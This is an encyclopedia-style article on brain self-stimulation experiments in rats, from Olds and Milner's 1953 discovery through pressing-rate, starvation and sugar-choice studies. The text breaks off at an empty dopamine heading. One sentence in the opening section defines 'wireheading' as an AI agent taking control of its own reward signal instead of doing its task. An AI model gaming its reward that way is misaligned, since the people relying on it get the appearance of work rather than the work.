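# Brain self-stimulation experiments and the origins of wireheading

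## The 1953 discovery and what Olds and Milner measured

Intracranial self-stimulation is behaviour in which an animal or a person performs an action, usually pressing a lever, that sends electric current into its own brain. James Olds, an American psychologist, and Peter Milner, a British electrical engineer who had retrained in psychology, discovered it in rats at McGill University in Montreal in 1953. Olds and Milner published the finding in December 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, and thousands of experiments built on it. Researchers call the property that makes an animal work for more of the current "brain stimulation reward", a term that doesn't specify what the current feels like, if it feels like anything. They have argued ever since the discovery about whether the current gives pleasure, creates a drive or strengthens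 a habit. The experiments also inspired the term "wireheading", which AI researchers now use for an agent that takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task.

### Reward before 1953

Olds and Milner described their result in the vocabulary of conditioning. Reinforcement is an increase in how often an action occurs because of what followed it. For example, a rat that gets food after pressing a lever will press the lever more. In the 1930s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed the standard apparatus, the operant chamber or Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever that delivers a reward when the animal presses it. The animal sets its own pace, and the experimenter counts the presses. If the experimenter disconnects the reward, the animal presses less and less, a decline psychologists call extinction. A period of extinction also serves as a control, because it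 shows how much a rat presses the lever without a reward.

The second technique came from Zurich, where the physiologist Walter Hess had worked out how to stimulate the brain of an animal that was awake and moving. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, an essay Olds wrote years after the discovery, describes the method. Hess fixed a small plaque to the skull, from which a wire ran deep into the brain. Insulation covered all but the tip of the wire, so the current acted on a small region. Once the scalp had healed, a long, loose lead from the ceiling connected the animal to a stimulator and left it about as free as a dog on a long leash. This way, Hess found places in the cat's brain where current prepared the animal to fight or flee, and others where it brought on rest.

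Under the leading theory of the day, nobody expected an animal to want such a current. The psychologist Clark Hull had proposed this theory, called drive reduction, and it dominated thinking about motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, according to *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, a later attempt to repair it. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that energises and directs behaviour. Olds (1958) explained the reasoning in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. A lack of food, or damage to tissue, sends a flood of signals into the nervous system. This flood is the drive, and it stirs the animal into activity of every kind. Eventually one of the animal's actions, such as pressing a lever for food, makes the flood subside. The drop strengthens the link between the animal's surroundings at that moment and the action it had just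 performed, so the same surroundings prompt the same action next time.

On this account, reward is only the reduction of something unpleasant. In his later essay, Olds summarized the theory as a law: "Learning occurs only when discomfort is relieved." The theory was simple and fit with evolution, since an animal that acts to end hunger and injury will tend to survive. It also had some experimental support. Neal Miller of Yale University, whom Olds called its chief proponent, showed that food placed directly in a rat's stomach would reinforce behaviour even though the rat had tasted nothing, according to *Neuroscience*, a page on a website about Miller's work. Olds still disliked the theory because he thought it didn't explain well why creatures seek novelty, excitement and good food when they are in no discomfort.

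### The misplaced electrode

Olds came to McGill in 1953 on a postdoctoral fellowship to work with Donald Hebb, a psychologist who wanted to explain behaviour in terms of the brain. Olds knew a good deal about learning but almost nothing about surgery, so Milner, then a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. The target was the reticular formation, a net-like region in the core of the brainstem that physiologists had recently linked to waking and arousal. According to Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, Milner and another student, Seth Sharpless, had already developed a theory that activity in this region underlies positive reinforcement. But when they tested it, rats tended to avoid the parts of a maze where they had received the current.

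A rat's brain runs from the olfactory bulbs at the front, which handle smell, through the forebrain and midbrain to the hindbrain and spinal cord. Olds aimed the electrode at the midbrain but missed. The septal area lies well forward of the midbrain, near the midline of the forebrain. The hypothalamus, below and behind the septal area at the base of the forebrain, helps control eating, drinking, body temperature and sex. The medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of nerve fibres, runs through the outer part of the hypothalamus on each side and connects the front of the brain with the midbrain.

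Olds gave the fullest early account in a 1956 *Scientific American* article, which Thompson (1999) quotes at length in *James Olds*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. Olds put a rat in a large box with corners labelled A to D and gave it a mild pulse of current whenever it went to corner A. The rat returned several times, then wandered elsewhere and fell asleep, but the next day it seemed even more interested in corner A. Olds and his colleagues assumed at first that the current made the rat curious.

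The experimenters then tried to draw the rat away by pulsing the current each time it stepped towards corner B. It reached the corner within five minutes. They could send the rat to almost any spot in the box by giving it a short pulse for every step in the right direction and a longer series when it arrived. Next, on a T-shaped platform, the rat learned to turn right for stimulation and later, after some guidance, to turn left when the experimenters switched sides. Finally, they kept food from the rat for 24 hours, baited both arms of the T with mash, and turned on the current when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat ran to that point and stopped every time, never going on to the food.

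Accounts differ on what each man did. In Thompson's version, Olds went in alone on a Sunday morning to check the equipment, saw the rat return to the place where he had last given it a shock, and went home announcing a real discovery, which he showed to the laboratory on Monday. *Remembering Peter M. Milner (1919–2018)*, a McGill University obituary by a former colleague, credits both men with the observation. In *Olds et Milner*, the historian Barbara (2019) describes repeated lever pressing as the first sign of the effect, but in Olds's own accounts the lever came later. Barbara also gives Milner a more active part. In this version, Milner first suspected that the animal was abnormal because its behaviour contradicted his own results, but he still asked for a check on the electrode, and an X-ray revealed the mistake.

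Olds's recollections changed too. In the 1956 article he wrote that the group had set out to look for positive as well as negative effects. Nine years later, in the review *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, he wrote that he had "more or less" expected the rat to dislike the current. In the later essay he traced the idea of a rewarding shock to a 1953 talk by Miller, whose title he had briefly misread. The enclosure is five feet across in one account and three in another. These differences are small, but they show that the discovery story rests on memory, so no detail of it should be given much weight.

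The exact location of the electrode in the first rat is uncertain. Norgren, a former student of Olds's, writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015) that the rat died before the experimenters had finished with it, and that they could not recover its brain for examination under a microscope. An X-ray can show that an electrode is in the forebrain, but not which tissue surrounds the tip. That probably explains why accounts variously describe the site as the septal area, the basal forebrain, a nerve pathway from the smell-related cortex, and a spot "in or near the hypothalamus".

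The discovery depended on more than luck. Hess had already stimulated many of the same structures in cats. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs tested more than 400 sites in cats and found three where current made the animals purr, all in the rear part of the lateral hypothalamus. Olds later got his fastest self-stimulation from the same area in rats. Norgren's explanation is that Hess and Frederic Gibbs were physicians studying involuntary bodily functions and convulsions, whereas Olds had written his doctoral thesis on operant learning and recognized what he was seeing. Baumeister (2006), in *Serendipity and the cerebral localization of pleasure*, recounts that the psychiatrist Robert Heath had also seen pleasurable responses in his patients before 1953 but missed their importance.

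### From one rat to fifteen

The effect was hard to repeat. Olds recalled that some rats with electrodes near the original point seemed to favour the current while others seemed to dislike it. He and Milner needed a way to score many sites on one scale without an experimenter delivering the current, so they switched to the Skinner box. Norgren writes that the laboratory did not own one, so Milner built it.

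The first rat in the box took two to five minutes to learn and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter cut the current, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Once the current was back on, a single free pulse was enough to start it pressing again, an effect later researchers called priming.

Olds and Milner used 15 male rats for the 1954 paper. The site-by-site figures below are second-hand, taken from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for British school students. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, which quotes the paper directly, gives the same daily schedule and scoring method.

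The experimenters implanted an electrode in one region of each rat's brain and gave the rat three days to recover. They set the voltage for each rat, between 0.5 and 5 volts, just high enough to have a noticeable effect on its behaviour. Each day of testing had three hours of acquisition, when a press delivered current, followed by 30 minutes of extinction, when it delivered nothing. Some rats were tested for two days and others for four, so the analysis covered only the first six hours of acquisition for each. Afterwards the experimenters killed the rats and examined their brain tissue to identify the electrode sites, which had not been confirmed this way for the first rat.

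Olds and Milner scored each rat by the share of time it spent responding. They divided each session into 30-second intervals and counted an interval as time spent responding if the rat pressed the lever at least once in it.

| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
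| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |

Comparing the figures along each row shows the effect of the current. All four rats with septal electrodes pressed the lever through most of the session when it delivered current and largely stopped when it didn't. Even the least active of them pressed in about 540 of the 720 half-minute intervals in six hours. The rat with an electrode in the mammillothalamic tract, a bundle of fibres running up from the hypothalamus, pressed nearly as often. Current to the hippocampus, the corpus callosum or the caudate nucleus made little difference.

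At the medial geniculate, a relay station for hearing, the pattern reversed. Both rats left the lever alone when it delivered current and pressed it in a fifth to a third of the intervals when it didn't. Olds later explained that he and Milner had chosen a very small box and a very large lever so that rats would often press by accident at first, which made it possible to detect a drop in presses if the current was punishing.

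The score is coarse. A rat that pressed once every 30 seconds and a rat that pressed every second could both reach 100%, so the septal figures show that pressing was steady but not how fast it was. (Olds later measured thousands of presses an hour at other sites.) The samples are also tiny, with a single rat at five of the nine sites. The results for the tegmentum, the part of the midbrain that contains the original reticular target, are hard to interpret. One rat there responded 77% of the time with the current on, but one responded 81% of the time with it off, and the ranges don't show whether that was the same animal. If it was, its pressing had little to do with reward. The septal result is the most reliable, because it held in four rats and the gap between the two conditions was very large.

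### What the paper claimed

Olds and Milner concluded that electric current is rewarding at many places in the lower parts of the brain. Neither the paper's wording nor its table supports the idea of a single "reward centre". They called the control that septal stimulation gave over a rat's behaviour extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation". That claim went further than their data, which contained no comparison with food or water. A test in a baited T-maze supported the claim, but it used only one rat.

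Olds and Milner carefully defined "rewarding" by what the rat does. They wrote that the current was rewarding "in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself" often and regularly when it can. Skinner also focused on behaviour. In a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022), he described rats pressing a lever for current, noted some puzzling differences from behaviour reinforced with food, and called the discovery an important step in physiology, without mentioning pleasure.

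Others immediately interpreted the results in terms of pleasure. Barbara reports that the *Montreal Gazette* wrote about the brain's pleasure area in 1954, and two years later Olds himself wrote of "pleasure centers". Norgren points out that psychologists of the period treated reinforcement as another word for reward, and took reward to mean pleasure, so going from reinforcement to pleasure hardly seemed like an inference.

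Shizgal shows where the inference from pressing to pleasure can fail. People and animals tend to repeat what they enjoy, but that doesn't mean they enjoy everything they repeat. Pleasure in the ordinary sense involves awareness, which draws on attention and working memory, both of which are limited. A brain would work badly if every signal controlling action had to pass through awareness, so much of what guides behaviour probably never reaches it. A rat's pressing could therefore come from processes that involve no feeling. The 1954 measurements cannot settle whether the rats felt pleasure, because a rat would have pressed in the same half-minute intervals whether it enjoyed the current, was driven to seek it without enjoying it, or pressed because each pulse strengthened the act of pressing.

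### The damage to drive reduction

The finding was far more decisive against the idea that all reward is relief. If reward is a reduction in stimulation, an animal might work to turn a current off but should never work to turn one on.

Just before Olds and Milner's discovery, José Delgado, Warren Roberts and Neal Miller at Yale had obtained the result that the theory predicted. They stimulated structures deep in the brains of cats, and the cats learned to escape the current and to avoid whatever brought it on. The current acted as a drive and its end as a reward. However, Barbara notes that an electrode can cause aversion simply by exciting a sensory pathway that leads to pain, and Olds remarked that Miller could have produced the same reaction more easily by shocking the animal's paws. Olds and Milner's result is harder to explain this way, because it is much harder to think of an ordinary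 sensory nerve that a rat would want stimulated.

The McGill rats worked to turn the current on. They had no obvious need that it could relieve, since they could eat and drink normally outside the box. Olds argued in 1958 that this showed one implication of the theory to be false, because strong input to certain parts of the brain is rewarding. By then he could also show that the effect was common. Of 76 electrodes he had placed in an attempt to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random, 36 produced self-stimulation, 11 produced avoidance, and 29 produced neither.

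Defenders of the theory replied that each pulse might leave behind something unpleasant, like the itch of a mosquito bite, which the next pulse briefly relieved. To test this, Olds trained rats to run a maze for stimulation and looked at the first run of each day, about 24 hours after the last pulse, when any itch should have faded. The first run took an average of more than 100 seconds on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. The itch theory does not explain why the rats ran faster towards a current they had not yet felt that day. However, these rats were hungry, to make them comparable with a group running for food, so the experiment does not show that reward can occur without any background drive. The well-fed rats of 1954 are better evidence for that.

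A subtler defence is that the current calmed the animal by suppressing activity elsewhere in the brain. This was plausible for the kind of site where the effect was first found. In his 1965 review, Olds reported that stimulating the forebrain regions linked to smell, which he grouped with the septal area, often made rats less active, and that stimulation at some nearby points seemed to relieve pain or anxiety. But rats became more active when stimulated along the medial forebrain bundle, where he had by then located the strongest effects, and he found no such relief at some places in the hypothalamus. Shizgal adds that current at some rewarding sites makes a sated rat start eating again, so a rat that works for that current is not reducing a drive in any plain sense.

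Miller had found a region of the hypothalamus where current made rats eat at once and show every sign of true hunger. He planned to test whether switching the current off would act as a reward, as drive-reduction theory required, but the test was inconclusive because the rats pressed to switch the current on. His laboratory later found sites where a rat would repeatedly press one lever to start the current and then another to stop it.

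Drive reduction theory had other problems, such as explaining the appeal of money and other things that relieve no bodily need in themselves, but it did not collapse in 1954. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) describes how theories in which the attraction of a reward motivates the animal gradually replaced it, and notes that the older idea of drives as unpleasant states still appears in neuroscience from time to time.

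## How hard rats work for stimulation, and whether they starve

The 1954 scores showed that rats would press steadily for current, but not how fast they pressed or what they would give up for it. Over the next few years, Olds measured how fast and how long rats would press, and how much pain they would endure to do it. The results made self-stimulation famous. In an experiment published in 1965, some rats starved themselves, but only those that had electrodes in a particular place and could eat for just one hour a day. The popular story that a rat with an electrode and a lever will press until it starves to death omits both conditions.

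### Rates of pressing across the brain

In the apparatus Olds described in 1958, each press of a pedal turned on the current for half a second at most. To get more, the rat had to let go and press again. The pedal sat in front of the only opening in the box, so a rat that looked out would step on it by accident. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in each hour after that. They pressed at least 200 times in the first hour if the current was rewarding, but only two or three times in the whole experiment if it was punishing. These differences were large enough for Olds to classify most brain sites with little risk of error.

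The rewarding sites, nearly half of the 76 he sampled, lay in many parts of the hypothalamus and in most of the rhinencephalon, a group of older forebrain structures that anatomists had linked to smell. Rats avoided the current in small areas of the midbrain and in adjacent parts of the thalamus and hypothalamus. The speed of pressing also varied with the site:

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
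|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | Up to 7,000 |
| Rear of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400–1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | Up to about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

The top rate was almost two pedal presses a second. Rats with electrodes at the best sites learned very quickly. After the first pulse, a rat sniffed in the corners and handled whatever was in its way until it hit the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering and settled into pressing once or twice a second.

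To find out why sites differed, Olds raised the current in small steps. A stronger current excites cells farther from the electrode tip, so each step adds a ring of cells to those already firing. At some sites the rat pressed faster with almost every step, which suggested that reward cells surrounded the electrode for some distance. In the middle of the hypothalamus the rate rose, dipped and rose again, apparently because the current had spread into a punishing area. In the diagonal band, a bundle of fibres in the septal region, the rate jumped to about 500 presses an hour once the current was strong enough and stayed there even at 15 times that strength. Olds concluded that the top pressing rate at a site probably depends on how many rings of reward cells surround the electrode.

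### Pain and endurance

Olds measured how much pain rats would endure for the current by putting a lever at each end of a box and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross the grid to get three more pulses at the other. Olds increased the shock to its feet until it refused to cross. Rats tolerated far stronger shocks for brain stimulation when well fed than they did for food after 24 hours without eating. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

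This is good evidence that the current is a powerful reward, but the rats ran for food and for current in separate tests, so they never had to choose between the two. A day without food is also fairly mild deprivation, since researchers routinely keep rats on one short meal a day.

Other experimenters got rats to run uphill and leap over hurdles for the same reward. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, also recount an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the device that triggered their stimulation. The experimenter wasn't strong enough to pry it loose, and a mechanic at the air-force base where the work took place eventually used a motor from an aircraft's landing gear to pull it away.

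In daily one-hour sessions, one of Olds's rats, with an electrode at the rear of the hypothalamus, pressed about 5,000 times on each of 15 days, without slowing down during the hour. Another, with an electrode below the septal area, pressed steadily at about 750 times an hour. Olds reported that rats would maintain such rates for months.

He then left rats with the pedal for 48 hours. One of them, with an electrode towards the front of the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, a total of more than 52,000 presses. It then slept, woke up and went back to pressing at the same rate. Olds wrote that rats with hypothalamic electrodes went on for "as long as physiological endurance permitted", and Pallikaras and Shizgal write that rats may press until they drop from exhaustion. Neither description means that the rats died. Olds did not describe offering food during this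 test, so it measured stamina rather than a preference for current over food.

Rats with electrodes in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had first reported self-stimulation, slowed down during long sessions. One that pressed the pedal 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Olds thought that these rats were becoming sated, and he found nothing similar in rats with hypothalamic electrodes. Popular accounts of tireless rats therefore describe rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

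### Why counting presses is misleading

In 1962, William Hodos and Elliot Valenstein challenged the idea that Olds's rates rank rewards, so that a current a rat presses for 5,000 times an hour is more rewarding than one it presses for 1,000 times. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, credit them with the early objections that led researchers to look for better measures.

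Pressing rate is an unreliable measure of reward partly because of the shape of the curve that relates it to the strength of the current. Rats hardly press at all for a weak current. Above a certain strength they press much faster with each increase, and then the curve flattens because a rat can only press so fast. If a drug makes the current more rewarding, a rat on the steep part of the curve might double its rate, while a rat already pressing as fast as it can will show no change. No two electrodes sit in exactly the same spot, so different rats start at different points on the curve, and the same drug will seem to affect them differently.

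The rate also depends on things other than reward. A drug that makes a rat clumsy will slow its pressing even if it values the current as much as before, and a heavier lever can do the same. Hunger and sex hormones change the rate at some sites. Olds's curves from the middle of the hypothalamus show another complication, since a current that spreads into a punishing area can reduce pressing while still exciting all the reward cells it excited before.

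Choice experiments avoid some of these problems. In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal describes one in which he and Kent Conover made rats choose between a sugar solution and stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus. The rats chose sugar when the current was too weak to support pressing by itself. They also chose sugar over a somewhat stronger current, even though they had worked vigorously for that current when no sugar was available. They chose the stimulation every time only when the current was stronger still.

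Vigorous pressing in an otherwise empty box therefore shows only that the rat prefers the current to grooming, exploring or resting. To find out whether the rat would give up food for the current, an experimenter has to offer both.

### Rats that chose current over food

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let hungry rats press for food for one hour a day and made stimulation available during the same hour. Ten rats had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle and the rear of the hypothalamus, and four had electrodes in the septal area.

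Six of the ten spent most of the hour stimulating themselves, largely ignored the food and, in Routtenberg and Lindy's term, "self-starved". The other four maintained their weight, as did all four septal rats. The six starving rats had electrodes well inside the medial forebrain bundle, while the four of the ten that kept eating had electrodes farther to the side. Routtenberg and Lindy called these four "surviving" rats, which suggests that the other six died or were close to it.

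A study by G. Spies in the same journal volume used a T-maze with food in one arm and stimulation in the other. According to Rossi and Stutz's summary in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (1978), rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation to food even after long periods without eating, whereas rats with electrodes elsewhere did not. Both studies found that the electrode site was important, though they used different tasks.

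A hungry rat might ignore food because the current removes its hunger or otherwise interferes with eating, or because the rat is still hungry but prefers the current. Both research groups suggested versions of the first explanation. Spies proposed that stimulating the lateral hypothalamus sets off the signals that normally follow a meal, so the brain registers food the rat hasn't eaten. Routtenberg and Lindy pointed to changes in body temperature, blood sugar and physical activity, any of which could suppress eating.

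Rossi and Stutz designed an experiment to separate the two explanations, building on work they had published with a colleague in 1971. Each of 16 rats spent 30 minutes a day in a box with a lever for stimulation on one wall and a lever for water on the opposite wall, and got no water at any other time. After four days, Rossi and Stutz disconnected the stimulation lever and waited for drinking to recover. They had recorded the timing of every pulse on magnetic tape, and they now played the tapes back so that each rat received the same pattern of stimulation as before without pressing for it. They later repeated the procedure with food.

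Eight of the rats almost completely neglected water when they could press for stimulation, and the same eight neglected food. The other eight kept pressing for both food and water. But when the rats received stimulation without having to press for it, neither group worked for significantly less food or water. If the current had removed hunger or made the rats too agitated to eat, it should have done so whether or not they controlled it. Evidently the rats still had an appetite, and the first eight neglected food and water because pressing for stimulation kept them away from both. Rossi and Stutz also found no sign that the current made the rats eat, drink or gnaw, which is further evidence against a direct effect on hunger or thirst.

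The rats again divided by electrode position. Seven of the eight that neglected food and water had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area where fibres of the bundle converge. The other eight had electrodes outside the bundle, three of them close by in the lateral hypothalamus.

It is less clear why the site matters. The rats that neglected food had also pressed much faster for stimulation before the choice tests began, so the current was probably more rewarding for them. Rossi and Stutz acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of location from that of a stronger reward. To do so, they would have needed a site outside the bundle that produced equally fast pressing, and nobody had reported one. They thought the bundle matters because its fibres are tightly packed, so one electrode can excite many at once.

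### How much depends on the schedule

In both the Routtenberg and Lindy experiment and the Rossi and Stutz experiment, rats could eat only during the short period when stimulation was available. A rat that spent the session pressing the stimulation lever couldn't make up the missed food later.

Rats with short feeding periods can starve even without an electrode. According to a 2019 discussion of the starvation story on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a forum where users check popular claims, a surprisingly large proportion of rats died in experiments from the 1950s and early 1960s that gave them a running wheel and only limited access to food. The experimenters often mentioned these deaths only in a footnote. The electrode studies show, however, that the position of the electrode decides which rats starve.

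Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported in 1964 on a rat that had continuous access to stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in all. The rat must have been eating and drinking, because it couldn't have kept up that pace for 20 days without water and could hardly have done so without food. The average leaves room for sleep but doesn't show how much the rat got. At 5,000 presses an hour, it would have needed a little over eight hours a day to reach its total, and at 2,000 an hour, 21 hours. The case shows that unlimited access to the lever isn't always fatal, though a single rat can't establish what most rats would do.

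The current itself doesn't seem to harm the animals either. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015), researchers stimulated the medial forebrain bundle on both sides of rats' brains continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, stabilized within one to three weeks and then gained weight while the stimulation continued. The researchers went too far when they wrote that this refuted the old idea that the reward of stimulation trumps the need to eat, because their rats had no lever and never had to choose between the two. Consistent with the replayed tapes, the experiment shows that rats can eat while receiving stimulation they don't have to work for.

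Rats that have to choose between food and stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle don't always choose the stimulation. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017), mildly hungry rats, at about 90% of their normal weight, chose between stimulation and sugar pellets. They either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference, depending on the frequency of the stimulation pulses and the size of the sugar reward.

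Rats' choices also depend on how much work each reward takes. In Green and Rachlin's *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, rats had two levers that delivered different rewards, and the experimenters varied how many presses each reward required. Rats readily switched between stimulation and food, or between stimulation and water, when one required fewer presses than the other. They switched much less readily between food and water.

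Shizgal describes a related result that Steven Hursh and Benjamin Natelson published in 1981. When a rat can get food only in the test box and has to press more for each portion, it presses more and eats nearly as much as before, but when stimulation takes more presses, the rat settles for much less of it. In Rossi and Stutz's experiment, each burst of current took one press, which is about the least work stimulation can require. If each burst had taken 50 presses, the rats would probably have eaten more, although Rossi and Stutz did not test this.

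The choice can also depend on how recently the rat was stimulated. Pallikaras and Shizgal cite a T-maze experiment in which thirsty rats chose stimulation over water if they had just received free stimulation, but chose water after a long delay. A rat that keeps pressing a lever has always just been stimulated, which may help explain why the rats in the one-hour sessions so rarely left the lever to eat.

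The evidence supports a much narrower claim than the popular one, which is that many hungry rats with an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle will give up their only meal of the day if strong stimulation that takes little effort to get is available at the same time. Some retellings may also have mixed in results from drug research. The forum discussion quotes a Wikipedia sentence that describes rats forgoing food "to the point of starvation" for either brain stimulation or intravenous cocaine, and traces it to two separate experiments, Routtenberg and Lindy's and one that Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise published in 1985. In the 1985 experiment, rats had unlimited access to cocaine or heroin for 30 days, and 90% of those taking cocaine and 36% of those taking heroin died.

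## The case that stimulation gives pleasure

The simplest explanation for why a rat would give up its only meal to press a lever is that the current feels good. Olds named this view in his October 1956 *Scientific American* article *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, which proposed that motivation, like sensation, has local centres in the brain. He assumed that the rewarding sites were part of circuits that "would be excited by satisfaction of the basic drives", such as hunger, thirst and sex. On this view, a hungry rat enjoys its food because eating excites these circuits, and an electrode produces the same enjoyment by exciting them directly.

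### Pulled by pleasure

Olds set out the theory more fully in 1958. He preferred the older, hedonistic view that behaviour is "pulled forward by pleasure as well as pushed forward by pain" to the drive-reduction theory, which explained behaviour only by pain and relief from it. His maps seemed to give these two forces a physical basis, since rewarding and punishing sites lay in largely separate parts of the brain. The rewarding area was also far larger, so he doubted that the brain works mainly to reduce its own excitation.

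Drive-reduction theorists usually replied to such arguments by asking why behaviour that repairs no damage would have evolved. Olds answered in his later essay, also called *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. An animal that looks for food only when it is starving is always close to death, but one that eats whenever it finds food, and keeps eating after its hunger has gone, builds up reserves for lean years. Olds thought that enjoyment keeps the second animal eating.

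Experiments on feeding supported Olds. Miller had made rats eat by stimulating a region of the hypothalamus, and that region was among the most rewarding in the brain. Rats tried to escape stimulation of a nearby region that made them stop eating. If hunger were a discomfort and fullness a relief, they should have avoided the first kind of stimulation and sought the second. Olds concluded that eating reinforces itself, and that the animal enjoys it until the satiety mechanism takes effect.

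Olds also had a theory of how pleasure and pain combine. His experiments suggested that the systems for reward and punishment inhibit each other, and he proposed that both act on a third area, which adds up rewards and subtracts punishments. The animal would then be in a single overall state, "somewhere between very good and very bad", which would shape what it did next. He admitted that the evidence for this was limited.

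### Hunger and hormones

If electrodes activate the circuits for natural pleasures, a rat should work harder for current when it wants the natural reward more. To test this, Olds ran rats hungry and full on alternate days, raising the current every eight minutes. Many pressed faster when hungry, but only within a narrow range of currents. One rat pressed three times as often when hungry at 10 microamperes, but hunger made no difference at any other level. Another showed the effect only at 25 to 35 microamperes.

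Olds found that at the rear of the hypothalamus, electrodes close to a spot about 1.25 millimetres from the midline needed the least current for hunger to affect the rate of pressing, and electrodes farther away needed more. He inferred that cells concerned with food reward lay at that spot, and that hunger changed the rate when the current was just strong enough to reach them. He didn't think this was the brain's only centre for food reward, because he found similar effects farther forward.

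To test the role of the sex drive, Olds castrated trained rats and measured their pressing rates for two weeks as their levels of androgens (male sex hormones) fell. He then injected testosterone, and the rates recovered. The clearest case was a rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus. It pressed readily for 15 microamperes when its hormone level was high, but wouldn't press even for 55 when the level was low. Olds repeated the cycle several times in this rat with the same result.

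Olds then measured the effects of testosterone and hunger in 16 animals with electrodes at various sites. Where one made a rat press faster, the other made it press more slowly. This is his best evidence that electrodes tap particular natural rewards. If hunger just made rats more restless, it should have raised the rate at every site.

The evidence has weaknesses, however. Olds compared the 16 animals at a single high current, although his own tests had shown that an effect of hunger can appear at one current level and disappear at the next. Pressing rate is also a poor measure of reward. And a link with hunger doesn't show that the stimulation gives pleasure, because a hungry rat might want the current more without enjoying it more.

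### Sugar and current on one scale

Better evidence that stimulation resembles a natural reward came from experiments that let rats choose between the two. In *Competition and summation between rewarding effects*, Conover and Shizgal (1994) gave rats two empty drinking spouts. Touching one squirted strong sugar solution into the rat's mouth through a tube, and touching the other delivered a train of electrical pulses. The sugar drained out through a second tube in the stomach, so the rat never filled up.

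These rats turned down moderate stimulation when they could have sugar instead. They must have been comparing the two rewards and choosing the larger, because a rat that took any current strong enough to be worth having would have taken the moderate stimulation.

Conover and Shizgal then tested whether rats could add the two rewards together. They paired the sugar with a train of 43 pulses, which one rat had valued about as much as the sugar, and let the rat choose between the pair and stimulation alone. The rat had given up sugar alone for a train of about 48 pulses, but it gave up the pair only for a train of 68. The combination was therefore worth more to the rat than the sugar alone. Shizgal compares this to weighing objects on a pan balance. The balance can add up the mass of two objects because both have mass, and a rat can add sugar to current only if both have some property that its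 brain measures.

It is still unclear how a crude wire that fires thousands of cells at once could produce a signal that means anything to a rat. Shizgal's answer is that the current acts at a late stage in the brain's calculations. At earlier stages, the brain keeps track of what a reward is, such as sweet or salty. To choose between different rewards, it has to reduce each one to a single quantity, how much it is worth, and at that stage only the total amount of firing matters. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path*, describe this as the difference between sweetness and goodness. As an overfed rat tastes stronger and stronger sugar solutions, the sweetness may keep rising while the goodness levels off or falls. On this account, stimulation would supply goodness without any taste.

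Two further experiments supported this account. In the first, Conover, Shizgal and a colleague gave rats a diuretic that depleted their salt. The rats then gave up effective stimulation for salty water, which they didn't do when they had enough salt, but the value of the stimulation itself hardly changed. In the second, Conover and Shizgal closed the stomach drain, and the rats took in about 30 millilitres of sugar solution in half an hour, a very large meal. By the end, the rats no longer preferred stimulation with sugar to stimulation alone, and two of them preferred stimulation alone. The meal had made the taste unpleasant, or at least something to avoid, while the value of the current stayed the same.

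The two rats that came to avoid the sugar behaved as Olds's idea of a running total would predict, with the bad taste subtracting from the reward of the current. But the experiments weaken his argument from hunger. If electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus activated a circuit specific to food reward, a large meal should have made the current less rewarding. The results don't strictly conflict with Olds's, since he found hunger effects only at some sites and currents. Together, they suggest that brain stimulation reward is not generally linked to one bodily need.

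The experiments show that rats rank stimulation and sugar on a common scale of value. This fits the pleasure view well, since pleasure is an obvious candidate for what a rat compares when it chooses between the two. But the ranking could equally reflect how strongly the rat wants each one. Shizgal defines the value as the brain's estimate of how much a thing would contribute to the animal's fitness, and a brain could make that estimate without any feeling.

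### Dopamine and the anhedonia hypothesis

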